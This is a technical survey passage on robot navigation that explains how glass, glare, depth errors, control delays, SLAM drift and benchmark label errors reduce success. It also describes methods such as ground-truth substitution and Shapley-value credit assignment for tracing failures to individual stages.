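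Guo and colleagues recorded 2.1 kilometres of driving past glass doors, partitions and outside walls, and ran several methods on the recordings. MonoGlass3D, which predicts the position of glass from a single image, marked 98.1% of the glass within 2 metres of the robot, but it wrongly marked an average of 290 free cells, each a metre across, as occupied at any time. GlassGuard, using the same camera view, marked 84.4% of the nearby glass and about 17 free cells. With a panoramic camera, it marked 89.1% of the nearby glass and about 15 free cells.

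MonoGlass3D scores high partly because the scoring accepts an obstacle in a neighbouring cell. On a measure without this allowance, MonoGlass3D found 61% of the glass at some point in the recordings, and GlassGuard found 82%.

On four of the recordings, using later views to find and remove doubtful panes reduced the total number of false cells by 10%, but it also reduced coverage of glass within 2 metres from 97.1% to 91.7%. For a robot moving slowly among people, missing glass may be a worse error than false cells. Guo and colleagues show examples where the planner's path runs through glass until GlassGuard adds the pane, but they did not measure how often a robot collided or reached its goal.

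Glare on polished floors and glass mostly causes false obstacles. Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, tested a robot with a depth camera. The camera projects an infrared pattern and calculates distance from how two lenses record it. Reflections distort the pattern, leaving holes in the depth image and spikes where nothing exists. Under severe glare, the ordinary map marked 43% of free space as occupied. The robot made almost seven emergency stops every 10 metres and completed 28.6% of its runs.

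Tsai trained a small network to give each pixel a reliability R between 0 and 1. If R is below 0.3, the pixel does not change the map. Otherwise, the occupancy p of its cell changes as follows:

p_new = 0.85 × p + 0.15 × R × o

Here o is 1 if a reading shows an obstacle and 0 if it does not. With this rule, the share of free space marked as occupied fell to 5.6%, emergency stops fell to fewer than one every 10 metres, and the success rate rose to 91.4%. On routes that the robot completed with both maps, the average time fell from 85 to 49 seconds because the robot took fewer detours.

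The formula could also leave a real obstacle off the map. A cell is marked occupied when p reaches 0.7. If every reading of a chair leg has a reliability of 1, p rises from 0.5 to above 0.7 in four updates. But if the reliability is always 0.6, p levels off at 0.6, and the chair leg never appears on the map. Tsai warns that the method may leave out obstacles near large mirrors, wet floors and glass façades, and suggests that the robot slow down and look again when too much of the image is unreliable. The main results report emergency stops and completed runs, so they do not show whether collisions became more common.

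Raising the threshold for R from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced false obstacles further, to 3.5%, but success fell to 82%. The stricter setting also rejected correct readings at the edges of objects, and the map showed less of the real free space.

A robot can also replace bad readings instead of ignoring them. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a camera that measures distance from the travel time of light. When most of the camera's pixels fail, a network estimates depth from the colour image, using the remaining valid pixels to set the scale. The estimates replace only the invalid readings. The filled-in map covered more obstacles than a map from the robot's laser scanner alone.

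Predicted depth can still produce a usable map. In a simulated corridor, a robot using depth from a small network trained for corridors did as well as one using perfect depth, with the same success rate, no collisions and a 0.2-second difference in travel time. But the network was less accurate at the close range where Sharma and colleagues' robot had to steer between boxes, and its developers do not consider it ready for general use without supervision.

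### When a better image score gives a worse map

If false obstacles and false free space have different consequences, a single accuracy score for the map cannot predict how well the robot will do. In *AquaBEV-Nav*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared networks that predict a small overhead occupancy map from one underwater image. The robot combines these maps into a larger one as it surveys a simulated reef.

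The table gives the IoU, or overlap with the true obstacles, for single images and for the combined map. In this version of the combined map, each cell keeps the highest occupancy from any image. The last column shows how much of the survey the robot covered across ten reefs using each network's map.

| Network | IoU, single images | IoU, combined map | Survey coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPVFormer | 11.0% | 21.9% | 68.3% |
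| SurroundOcc | 16.0% | 27.4% | 49.2% |
| MonoScene | 21.5% | 22.5% | not tested |
| GaussianFormer | 27.6% | 27.1% | 43.2% |
| AquaBEV-Nav | 37.5% | 45.2% | 89.0% |

MonoScene beats SurroundOcc on single images but loses to it on the combined map. When the robot adds more images, GaussianFormer's score falls slightly, while TPVFormer's doubles. More views help only if the network puts an obstacle in the same place each time. If the position varies, keeping the highest value when combining views makes the obstacle thicker on the map, as happened to VLFM's door frames.

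The results also depend on how the software combines the images. When each cell instead takes the average of all its predictions, GaussianFormer has the best obstacle map, with an IoU of 44.7% against 41.4% for AquaBEV-Nav, and SurroundOcc drops to 11.8%.

The three other networks that controlled the robot ranked in exactly the opposite order on survey coverage as on single-image score. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, and AquaBEV-Nav, the researchers' own system, came first on both measures. But the planner, the controller and the recognition of survey targets were the same in every run, so the large differences in coverage came from the maps. None of these runs ended in a collision, so the poorer maps reduced the robot's coverage but not its safety.

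IoU is a poor guide to how a map error affects the path because it ignores how far a misplaced cell is from its true position. Suppose a wall is one cell thick and the network places it one cell too far back. The overlap is zero, just as it would be if the wall were 3 metres out of place. A planner that keeps a safe distance from walls would hardly change its route in the first case, but might send the robot into the wall in the second.

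Distance was also the networks' main difficulty. Errors along the line of sight accounted for 53% to 70% of the false obstacle cells. In one check of 63 distant structures, the networks predicted 55 in the right direction. Dong and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that grows with the error in an obstacle's predicted distance, and the single-image IoU rose from 29.5% to 36.0% with a network of the same size.

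## From a planned path to physical movement

A path through free space is safe only if the robot stays on it. Wheels slip, floors slope and motors respond late, so a robot that plays back a fixed list of commands soon leaves its path. Robots therefore use feedback control, in which a controller compares the robot's estimated pose with the planned one many times a second and adjusts the commands to reduce the difference.

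### What feedback corrects

Zhao, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-Loop Benchmarking of Stereo Visual-Inertial SLAM Systems*, steered a simulated robot with a simple law:

forward speed = planned speed + k₁ × distance behind plan

turn rate = planned turn rate + k₂ × sideways error + k₃ × heading error

The gains k₁, k₂ and k₃ set how strongly the robot responds. Suppose the mug robot should drive straight down the hall at 0.5 metres per second, and its gains are 1, 2 and 1.5, with distances in metres and angles in radians. A wheel slips and leaves the robot 10 centimetres behind plan and 5 centimetres to the right. The controller raises the speed to 0.6 metres per second and turns the robot left at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second. Once the robot points about 4 degrees to the left of the path, the heading term cancels the sideways term, and the robot drives back towards the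 path at that angle. As the sideways error shrinks, the heading term straightens the robot.

To correct for wheel slip, the controller needs only the robot's current position. If that position is estimated from wheel odometry alone, the estimate doesn't include the slip, so the controller doesn't correct for it.

Feedback also can't correct an error in the estimate itself. If the estimated sideways position is the true one plus an error b, the controller brings the estimate to zero, and the robot ends up at −b. When the estimate is 30 centimetres too far to the left, a perfect controller drives the robot 30 centimetres to the right of its path, so it hits the frame of a doorway with 20 centimetres to spare on each side. Higher gains make the robot reach this offset sooner but don't reduce it.

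*Borrowed Eyes* (2026) measured both errors on a tiny drone that got its position from a camera on a four-legged robot. While hovering, the drone was typically 37 to 53 millimetres to the side of its target. The camera's estimate was typically 35 to 46 millimetres from the drone's true position. We would expect errors of similar size if the controller follows its estimate closely, but the similarity doesn't prove that one error caused the other.

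### Delay

An accurate estimate can still be out of date by the time the controller uses it. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and acting on a 100-millisecond-old estimate is 15 centimetres past its estimated position. On a straight path at a steady speed, this mainly makes the robot brake and turn late. If the robot is turning at 1 radian per second, its heading estimate is also off by about 6 degrees.

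Delay can turn a correction into a growing oscillation. Suppose the mug robot is 10 centimetres to the right of its path, and at each update it removes half of the error it measures. With current measurements, the error falls to 5 centimetres, then 2.5, and so on. With measurements three updates old, the robot is back on the path after two updates but keeps correcting for the 10 centimetres it measured earlier. It swings 12.5 centimetres to the left, then 15 to the right, and the swings keep growing. If it removes only a quarter of the measured error each time, it overshoots by less than 4 centimetres and then settles. Gentler control tolerates more delay but takes longer to correct a slip. *Borrowed Eyes* concluded that its drone needed faster position estimates, because stiffer control would not make it more precise.

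Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, deliberately added delays. A simulated car sent its camera images over a network to a computer that kept it in its lane at 30 kilometres per hour. The car drove 30 times under each condition.

| Added image delay | Added command delay | Runs completed | Sideways error in completed runs (95th percentile) |
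|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 100% | 2.3 m |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 93.3% | 2.7 m |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 50% | 3.9 m |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 36.7% | 9.3 m |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% | 4.6 m |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% | 13.2 m |

The largest drop came between total image delays of 136 and 211 milliseconds, which include about 62 milliseconds from the network and video encoding. The car travels about 1.8 metres in 211 milliseconds. The last column covers only runs that the car finished, so the error can look smaller under conditions where more of the bad runs ended early. For example, the fifth row has half the error of the fourth but a lower completion rate.

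The exact threshold depends on the controller. This one had errors of over 2 metres even without added delay, which left little margin, so a better controller might tolerate more delay.

Delays of this size occur on real robots even without a network. *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) traced each velocity command sent to a four-legged robot in a mine back to the laser scan it was based on, and found a median delay of 176 milliseconds. The scanner's driver software accounted for about 84 milliseconds of this. Matching scans to the map took a median of 100 milliseconds and occasionally 1.1 seconds, but this step ran in parallel, so a slow match did not delay the commands.

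A robot that checks its sensors too rarely has a similar problem. In *Stop to Decide*, a four-legged robot climbed a stepped platform whose top was 50 centimetres long, shorter than the robot itself. The robot recognised the top from the tilt of its body, and if it did so too late, it walked off the far edge. At 0.3 metres per second and 15 checks a second, it moved 2 centimetres between checks. When it climbed continuously, it overshot in 22 of 45 runs at 15, 20 and 30 checks a second. When it alternated one second of climbing with two seconds of standing still, and waited for its body to settle before deciding whether it had reached the top, it overshot in 1 of 45 runs. The pauses didn't require a faster computer, but the robot spent two thirds of the climb standing still.

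A robot that can't stop may compensate for the delay by predicting ahead, but prediction enlarges errors in the estimate. In a simulation in *Towards Agile Vision-Based Multi-UAV Flight* (2026), one drone followed another by camera and predicted the leader's movement 1.4 seconds ahead. Over that time, an error of 0.2 metres per second in the leader's estimated speed becomes a position error of 28 centimetres. With a filter that used only the leader's measured position, the follower became unstable while hovering and lost sight of the leader within about 5 seconds. With a different filter, it kept up through accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, until the leader left the camera's view.

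Single-network policies are vulnerable to delay as well as to the growing errors that imitation learning can cause. *Homeward* (2026) notes that when a robot arm's policy plans a chunk of actions from images a quarter of a second old, the arm repeats motion it has already made.

### SLAM tests in which the estimate steers the robot

Most SLAM benchmarks replay recorded data, so neither an error nor a delay in the estimate changes where the robot goes. Zhao and colleagues tested five SLAM systems both with and without using their estimates to control the robot. The systems were visual-inertial, meaning they combine camera images with readings from an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. A simulated wheeled robot followed six routes of about 50 to 240 metres through a virtual office, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second. The SLAM system ran in every test, but the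 controller received the robot's true pose in the open-loop tests and the system's estimate in the closed-loop tests.

The closed-loop tests used two inertial units, one better than the other. The robot drove each of the 36 combinations of route, speed and unit five times. The researchers counted a combination as failed if the robot's average distance from the desired route exceeded 10 metres. The table gives the delay and the closed-loop error at 1 metre per second with the better unit. Both error columns leave out failed routes.

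| System | Delay | Open-loop error | Closed-loop error | Combinations completed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 9 ms | 0.29 m | 1.12 m | 35 |
| MSCKF-VIO | 17 ms | 0.34 m | 2.18 m | 29 |
| GF | 32 ms | 0.19 m | 0.15 m | 35 |
| ORB-SLAM | 52 ms | 0.23 m | 0.27 m | 18 |
| VINS-Fusion | 74 ms | 0.32 m | 1.36 m | 5 |

ORB-SLAM had the second-lowest open-loop error but failed half of the closed-loop combinations. MSCKF-VIO completed 29 combinations despite having the highest open-loop error. Its failures all occurred with the cheaper inertial unit, on which it depends heavily because it can't match current camera images to places it passed long before. ORB-SLAM's closed-loop error of 0.27 metres covers only the three routes it completed at that speed, so the figure is misleading.

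GF provides the best evidence about delay. It is a version of ORB-SLAM that matches fewer, better-chosen image features and postpones calculations that aren't needed to estimate the current pose. GF and ORB-SLAM had similar open-loop errors, but GF completed almost twice as many combinations, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to its shorter delay.

At 1 metre per second, the 20-millisecond difference between GF and ORB-SLAM amounts to only 2 centimetres of travel, too little to directly put a robot 10 metres off course. But the camera produced an image every 33 milliseconds. GF could just keep up, while ORB-SLAM probably had to skip images and rely on the inertial unit for longer between corrections. Over that time, a constant acceleration error causes a position error that grows with the square of the time elapsed.

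A short delay alone does not ensure a low error. SVO was the fastest system and rarely failed, but its closed-loop error was about seven times GF's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that once the delay is down to about the time between images, developers should work on accuracy.

The failure limit was very generous, because a robot that strays 2 metres from its route in a real office would hit something. In these tests the robot could pass under the walls, which the researchers had raised a metre off the ground. The open-loop and closed-loop tests also ran on different computers, so small differences between the two error columns mean little.

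Open-loop accuracy, measured on recorded data, can carry over to driving. *BEV-ODOM2* (2025) compared a new camera-based odometry method with its predecessor on a real ground robot, which repeated four routes without laser correction after the start. The version that was more accurate on recorded data also followed the routes more reliably. These were two versions of one method, whereas Zhao and colleagues' systems differed widely in delay and in how much they relied on the inertial unit.

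### Repeatability and accuracy

Many robots return again and again to places they have visited before. For them, a consistent error can be harmless. Suppose that near its charging dock, the mug robot's position estimate is always 30 centimetres too far to the left. When its owner first parks it at the dock, at true position p, it stores p + b, where b is the error. On a later trip, the controller drives until the estimate matches the stored position:

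x + b = p + b, so x = p

The robot stops at the dock. It would stop 30 centimetres away if the goal came from an architect's floor plan, which doesn't contain the map's error. It would also miss the dock if the error changed between visits. This could happen if a loop closure moved the map but not the stored coordinates, as it did with Sier and colleagues' robot.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Task-driven SLAM Benchmarking for Robot Navigation*, measure accuracy and precision separately. The accuracy error is the average distance from the robot's stopping points to the true goal. The precision error is the average distance from those points to their average position. A robot that always stops within 2 centimetres of a spot 30 centimetres from the goal has an accuracy error of about 30 centimetres and a precision error of less than 2 centimetres.

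Precision is also easier to measure. A camera above each stopping place records a tag on top of the robot, and nobody has to measure where the cameras are relative to each other.

A small wheeled robot visited a set of stops five times in each simulated and real building. In simulation, when the robot completed the route, its precision error was consistently smaller than its accuracy error. SLAM-Toolbox, which uses a flat laser scan, and GF-GG, which uses a stereo camera, reached every stop in all five rounds. Their average precision errors in simulation were 1.75 and 6.41 centimetres, respectively. Other systems tended to either stop within about one robot width (30 centimetres) of the same spot or fail completely.

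Reusing a map from an earlier round improved precision, and in simulation it let the robot using ORB-SLAM3 reach every stopping place. In a 120-metre real-world test, ORB-SLAM3 failed while building that first map, so the robot reached fewer stopping places than when it started each round without a map.

Later work supports the distinction. *Improving Map Consistency in Graph-Based LiDAR SLAM* (2026) found that SLAM systems with similar absolute trajectory errors could differ noticeably in how well their maps of the same place agreed between visits. *High-Precision Docking of Differential-Drive Mobile Robots Through LiDAR and Vision Collaboration* (2026) describes a robot that stored its position relative to a cabinet front and a fixed tag, so its position in the building no longer mattered for the final approach. As in a smooth tunnel, the laser scan could not show the robot's position along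 the flat cabinet front, so a camera supplied the direction to the tag. The robot completed all 111 docking tasks, 101 of them at the first attempt. Its typical final errors were 1.5 millimetres forwards, 5.9 millimetres sideways and 0.24 degrees. The robot measured these errors with its own sensors, so they don't include any constant sensor error. However, such an error would cancel out if it was the same when the robot stored the position.

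Nabi Pour, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms*, used a laser tracker to check the positions that commercial robots reported. The median error ranged from 8.2 millimetres for a new industrial platform to 63.5 millimetres for the four-legged robot Spot, operating without a map. They describe another wheeled robot, the MiR250, as consistently offset by about 2.5 centimetres and suggest a uniform correction, which would remove the error only if its direction were constant as well as its size.

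Subtracting one fixed offset would probably leave most of the MiR250's errors, because they were similar in size but pointed in different directions. Their spread in the floor plane was 28.4 millimetres, slightly more than the average error of 25.6. If the errors all pointed the same way, the spread would be close to zero. The researchers had also already fitted the robot's coordinates to the tracker's, which removes any shift the errors share.

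Teach-and-repeat navigation makes the most use of consistent errors. Someone drives the robot along a route once, and the robot later repeats it by matching what it senses to what it recorded. *Robust Visual Teach-and-Repeat Navigation with Flexible Topo-metric Graph Map Representation* (2025) therefore skips the optimisation that would make the whole map consistent. In *Fast and Robust Bio-inspired Teach and Repeat Navigation* (2020), researchers corrupted the odometry during the repeat runs. The robot failed when the odometry was 30% off, because it strayed sideways by more than the width of the corridor. A competing method failed consistently when the odometry was 5% off.

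The same principle can protect a robot from drift while it explores. *A Unified Approach for Autonomous Volumetric Exploration of Large Scale Environments* (2020) gave a simulated robot many small local maps instead of one rigid map. The robot could safely drive through a place where drift had put a wall on the global map, because the local map showed the wall in the correct position relative to the robot. The robot avoided collisions in all tests up to the second-highest level of drift, while a method with a single rigid map often caused collisions even at low levels.

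All of this depends on the robot recognising the place again. *One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) describes global accuracy as unnecessary for teach-and-repeat, but its tests in a snowy Canadian forest show how matching to an earlier map can fail. When ORB-SLAM3 used a map from an earlier recording, it lost its position within 100 metres. One laser-based method worked well across the seasons. Another completed most of its runs, but its error reached 44.5% of the distance travelled when it used a summer map in winter.

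### Contact with the ground

Feedback control also fails when commands don't move the robot. Boxan and colleagues' tracked vehicle got partly stuck in snow 62 times, mostly on uphill routes. When the snow reached its chassis, the tracks lost contact with the ground and the motors spun freely, so a controller could have known the vehicle's exact position and still been unable to move it.

Rough ground creates a mapping problem too, because the robot's body hides the ground beneath it. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that climbs obstacles by raising and lowering four tracked flippers. Most controllers for such robots choose the flipper angles from a height map. The part of the map under the robot comes from earlier scans, which the software shifts according to the robot's estimated movement.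 Tracks slip and the body tilts suddenly on obstacles, so this estimate is least accurate on the terrain where the robot most needs its flippers.

Číhala and colleagues compared the robot's map with the true surface under its body and up to 1.5 metres ahead. The map error grew as the robot climbed over ground it had last seen from the flat approach. It fell on the way down, as the ground ahead came back into view. On a real pallet, the error peaked at five times its simulated value, and the share of map cells more than 10 centimetres off was 15 times higher.

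These errors had a mixed effect on the crossings. In simulation, all 12 map-based controllers scored 0.008 to 0.069 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for smoothness, tilt and ground clearance with the robot's own map than with a perfect one. On the real pallet, seven of the 12 scored slightly higher with the robot's own map. The researchers restarted the mapping before every crossing, which left little time for drift, and each score came from only ten crossings.

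The failure was much clearer when a log lay hidden in tall grass. The laser scanner measured the top of the grass, so the log was missing from the map. Where the log left a gap in the grass, the map showed a drop. One of the best map-based controllers reasonably responded to this apparent drop by lowering the front flippers, but they slid under the log and the robot got stuck.

The researchers' own controller crossed the log without using a map. It levels the body using measured tilt and checks whether the robot is moving. If the robot should be driving but its position has varied by less than about 2 millimetres over the last half second, the controller pushes all four flippers down to lift the body. Drift hardly affects this check, because it uses only half a second of motion. The log crossing was a single demonstration, but the controller also came second among the 13 on the real pallet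 when the others used the robot's own map. Its weakness is ground clearance, because without a map it can raise the body only after an obstacle is underneath.

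## Measuring what each stage costs by replacing it with the truth

Číhala and colleagues ran the same flipper controllers with the robot's own map and with a perfect one, so the difference in scores came from the map errors. In this method, called ground-truth substitution, an experimenter replaces one stage's output with the correct answer, leaves the other stages alone, and measures how much whole-task success rises. It is easiest in a simulator, which stores the true position of every object.

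Suppose again that the mug robot finds the kitchen in 90% of attempts, recognises the mug in 90% of those, and grasps it in 67% of those, for an overall success rate of 54%. If the robot instead gets the mug's identity from the simulator and the other two rates stay the same, success rises to 60%. Perfect grasping alone would raise it to 81%, so an engineer with time to improve only one stage should work on grasping.

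In the opposite experiment, controlled degradation, researchers start with a perfect input and add errors of a known kind and size. For example, *ERA*'s drift test added random errors to perfect movement estimates. This measures how much error the later stages can tolerate, whereas substitution measures how much a stage's present errors reduce performance.

### Reaching the goal without stopping

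A robot searching for an object has to reach it and decide to stop. In *STOPWATCH*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a single-network policy to imitate an expert program that explores by driving to frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored space. They tested the policy in 3,000 simulated episodes with kinds of object that had never been goals in its training. To succeed, it had to stop within 0.25 metres of a place with a clear view of the goal. The policy came that close in 76% of episodes but succeeded in 52%. In three quarters of the episodes where it came close but failed, it ran out of steps without ever stopping.

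The researchers then gave a policy of the same design a short, accurate text before each action. The text listed the kinds of object in view, indicated whether the goal was among them, and gave a range for the goal's distance, such as 0.5 to 1 metre. Success rose to 89%, and the policy never stopped in the wrong place.

Better stopping near the goal accounts for only part of this gain. Among episodes in which the policy got close, success rose from 69% to 95%, which alone would have brought whole-task success to about 73%. The text also raised the share of episodes in which the policy got close, from 76% to 94%, because without it the policy had often stopped at some other object first.

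Liu and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition, so the gain also includes whatever the second network learned from the text during training. Their final system allows a cleaner comparison because they could correct the text without changing the policy. One model writes the text from the camera images, and a separately trained policy model reads both and chooses the action. The table gives the results for 2,309 episodes with reliable labels.

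| What controls the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy with predicted text | 69.6% |
| Policy with predicted objects and true distance | 78.6% |
| Policy with true objects and true distance | 91.6% |
| Expert program | 96.1% |

The researchers corrected the distance first, and only when the perception model had found the goal. They did not try the other order, which might have divided the 22 points differently. They also examined what the perception model reported at the point that decided each failed episode. The model had underestimated the goal's distance in failures that make up 7.9% of all episodes, and had reported a goal that was not there or missed a visible one in another 13.1%. These shares are close to the 9 and 13 points gained by the two corrections, which makes the division more credible.

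When a single model wrote the text and then chose the action, success fell to 50.7%, below the 63.6% reached by a policy with no text. The combined model also recognised 70% of visible goals, compared with 78% for the separate perception model.

Researchers can also use substitution to compare real components. Liu and colleagues replaced their perception model with other vision-language models, keeping the same policy and supplying the true distance each time. The object F1 score falls when a model misses objects or reports objects that aren't there.

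| Perception model | Visible goals found | Object F1 | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, not trained for this task | 83.2% | 48.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 57.8% | 72.9% |
| The researchers' model | 77.9% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 58.6% | 81.4% |

Neither component score predicts how the models rank by success rate. The researchers' model found the fewest goals but had the second-highest success rate, because Qwen and Luna more often reported objects that weren't there. Astra had the highest success rate but took at least 9 seconds per step, compared with 1 second for the researchers' model.

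### Errors in the benchmark's own labels

The "truth" in these experiments comes from labels that people attached to the simulated buildings, and some of the labels are wrong. Under the benchmark's official scoring, the policy given true text succeeded in 72.6% of episodes. The expert program scored 72% by the same rules, so the other 27% of episodes are not necessarily the policy's fault.

In many of these failures, the robot had stopped correctly. For example, a robot told to find a couch got no credit for stopping at one labelled "sofa". Other objects had no label or the wrong one. Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes, checked the episodes by hand, and removed 23% of them.

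| | Official scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| LightNav-0, an earlier single-network policy | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Two-model system | 53.9% | 69.6% |
| Same policy with true text | 72.6% | 91.6% |
| Expert program | 72% | 96% |

The label errors lowered the scores of better systems more, since a robot that finds more couches loses more credit for them. They also made the gain from perfect perception look like 19 points instead of 22. The corrected scoring is stricter in one respect, since the goal must fill more than 5% of the image from where the robot stops. This lowered the score of another policy, Uni-NaVid, from 62.5% to 49.0% on a test with six kinds of object.

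Zhai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Modular Policy for Multi-Floor Object Navigation*, found a similar problem when they checked 100 episodes of their own system by hand. The system succeeded in 61, and they attributed 13 of the 39 failures to the benchmark. Without those 13 episodes, the system's success rate would be 70%.

### Adding errors to perfect perception

Xia and colleagues used controlled degradation on a system that follows written directions. The system pairs a language-model planner with a navigator that relies on 3D boxes around objects. The researchers started with a perfect list of the useful objects at each place, such as those mentioned in the directions, and then ran about 600 sets of directions in eight simulated buildings.

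To test the planner, the researchers deleted part of the list. Success was zero with no objects, and 41.0%, 41.5%, 41.8% and 44.3% with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the objects kept. It levelled off near 40% once the planner had a fifth of the objects, although they tested nothing between zero and a fifth. The list was also made up of useful objects, so a fifth of it helps the planner more than a fifth of everything in a room would.

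To test the navigator, they kept every object but shifted its box by a chosen amount.

| Overlap between shifted and true box (IoU) | Success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 35.9% |
| 20% | 31.2% |
| 40% | 32.9% |
| 60% | 31.6% |
| 80% | 36.0% |

For a cube one metre wide, an IoU of 80% corresponds to a shift of about 4 centimetres along each axis, and an IoU of 5% to about 54 centimetres. The smallest and largest shifts gave almost the same success rate.

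Many of these errors did not change where the robot stopped, because the simulator let it stand only at fixed viewpoints. The navigator calculated a target position from the box, then moved to the nearest allowed viewpoint. If two viewpoints are 2 metres apart in a hall and the correct target is between them, 30 centimetres from the second, the target can shift 60 centimetres towards the first and the robot will still go to the second, as it would with a perfect box. If the target shifts 80 centimetres, it is closer to the first viewpoint, and the robot stops 2 metres from where it should. If the correct target were almost midway between the viewpoints, a shift of a few centimetres could have the same effect.

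The result therefore applies to robots that choose among widely spaced viewpoints. A robot that drives freely has to use the calculated position, and a 54-centimetre error could send the mug robot into a door frame. The fixed viewpoints also hide the benefit of accurate boxes, because even with a perfect box the robot can't stop at a better place between two viewpoints. In *ERA*'s tests, where the robots relied on a detailed occupancy map, a 10% depth error made VLFM fail in most episodes.

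Real perception also makes errors that the experiment left out. Xia and colleagues replaced the perfect lists with the output of ESAM, a model that finds objects in 3D, trained to several levels of accuracy. The planner then succeeded in 30% to 34% of runs and the navigator in 23% to 26%. Even the best version of ESAM did worse than every deliberately damaged input except the empty list, including an otherwise correct list with four fifths of its objects missing.

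The researchers attribute the planner's lower success mainly to false detections. A falsely detected sink can lead the language model to mistake a hallway for a kitchen, while a missed sink leaves it with less information. The experiment had removed objects but had not added false ones.

The navigator's problem was the shape of the boxes. To go through a door, it drives in the direction of the box's shortest side, which is normally the door's thickness. If ESAM swaps the thickness and the width, the navigator plans a path along the wall instead of through the doorway. The experiment had moved the boxes without changing their shape, so its results don't show that box accuracy hardly matters in general.

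### A true location that the agent can't use

In *360CityArena*, Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents navigate a city better when told where they are. They built a simulation of Tokyo's Akihabara district from 360-degree videos of 85 streets. At each step, GPT-5 received a street view and chose where to look or move. In one condition, it also received a map with a red arrow marking its true position and direction.

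There were 25 tasks of each kind, so one task changes a success rate by 4 percentage points.

| Task | Without true location | With true location |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point marked on a map | 4% | 0% |
| Follow written directions | 8% | 8% |
| Find a landmark by name | 24% | 16% |
| Find a landmark from a photo | 44% | 48% |
| Name a shop from its position relative to another | 48% | 32% |

In map navigation, the agent completed one task when it wasn't given its true location and none when it was. Even the largest difference in the table is four tasks, so chance could explain it. People who knew the district completed 92% of the map tasks.

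The test doesn't show that location is unimportant. The agent had to read the arrow from an image and match the map to the streets in front of it, and Watanabe and colleagues suggest that this matching was the difficulty. In the map tasks, a separate image already marked the starting point and the goal, so the arrow added only the current position.

Substitution also reveals little when almost every run fails for another reason. If the mug robot's arm never grasps a mug, whole-task success stays at zero even with perfect localisation. GPT-5 most often failed because it got stuck or went in circles, which an accurate arrow on a map may not prevent.

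### Dividing the blame between stages

Suppose the mug robot succeeds in 30% of attempts. True perception raises this to 50%, a true map raises it to 40%, and both together raise it to 85%. The separate gains add up to 30 points, but the joint gain is 55. The other 25 points come from attempts in which both stages went wrong, so correcting only one was not enough.

Those 25 points don't belong to any single stage. An engineer who corrects perception first will credit it with 20 points and the map with 35. Correcting the map first gives the map 10 points and perception 45. Game theorists often use the Shapley value, which averages the credit over all possible orders. Here it gives perception 32.5 points and the map 22.5. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but correcting perception alone would still gain only 20 points.

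Correcting two stages together can also gain less than the sum of their separate gains. If a better detector and a camera on the arm would each prevent the same 20 failures in 100 attempts, either one alone raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and so does installing both. With six stages, there are 64 combinations of corrected and uncorrected stages, so researchers rarely test them all.

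Zhai and colleagues tested all four combinations of two corrections on a simulated robot that looks for objects in buildings with several floors. One correction replaced the robot's object detector with ground truth. The other replaced stair climbing with an instant move to the next floor, which counted as 20 steps.

| | Robot uses the stairs | Simulator moves the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 65.8% | 71.3% |
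| True objects | 79.4% | 86.5% |

The separate gains are 13.6 and 5.5 points, and the joint gain is 20.7, only slightly more than their sum. In this system, we can therefore treat the losses from perception and from stairs almost separately. Their sizes still depend on the buildings; in a different collection, moving the robot between floors added only 0.7 points with the real detector.

In 50 episodes that required a change of floor, the robot reached the staircase every time but got to the other floor in only 42% of them. When it failed, it usually got stuck on the stairs until time ran out.

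When Liu and colleagues gave their policy only the predicted distance, as text, success fell from 63.6% to 60.1%. Giving it only the list of predicted objects raised success to 68.7%, and adding the distance text to that list raised it slightly further, to 69.6%.

The gain from a better input also depends on the stage that uses it, so a gain measured with one method may not hold for another. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) doubled the width of the map available to two simple exploration methods. The success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.8% for a robot that headed for corners of the map, but only from 79.6% to 79.9% for one that headed for frontiers.

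Researchers can also trace the failure of a single run to a specific error. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into perception, memory, planning and decision. They look for a step where one of these gave a wrong output, replace that output with the correct one, and let the agent continue from there. If the run now succeeds, they count the error as a cause of the failure. If several corrections would each make the run succeed, they attribute the failure to the earliest error.

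Suppose the mug robot mistakes the bathroom for the kitchen at step 5 and plans a bad route out of it at step 20. If correcting either error would save the run, the rule attributes the failure to perception. This is a convention, since better planning would also have saved the run. The method also identifies no cause when a run can be saved only by correcting two errors together.

Chen and colleagues tested three navigation agents and found that supplying correct outputs rescued 81% to 97% of the failed runs, depending on the agent and the kind of error. But the correct plan comes from an expert program with a map of the whole building, so it can rescue a robot whose own plan was sensible given what it had seen. This makes planning look more at fault than it was.

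### Truth that the next stage was not built for

A stage trained on imperfect inputs may not make full use of perfect ones. Zhai and colleagues trained one policy on the output of their object detector and another on the true objects, then tested both policies with each kind of input.

| | Tested with the detector | Tested with true objects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the detector | 65.1% | 73.9% |
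| Trained with true objects | 65.8% | 80.6% |

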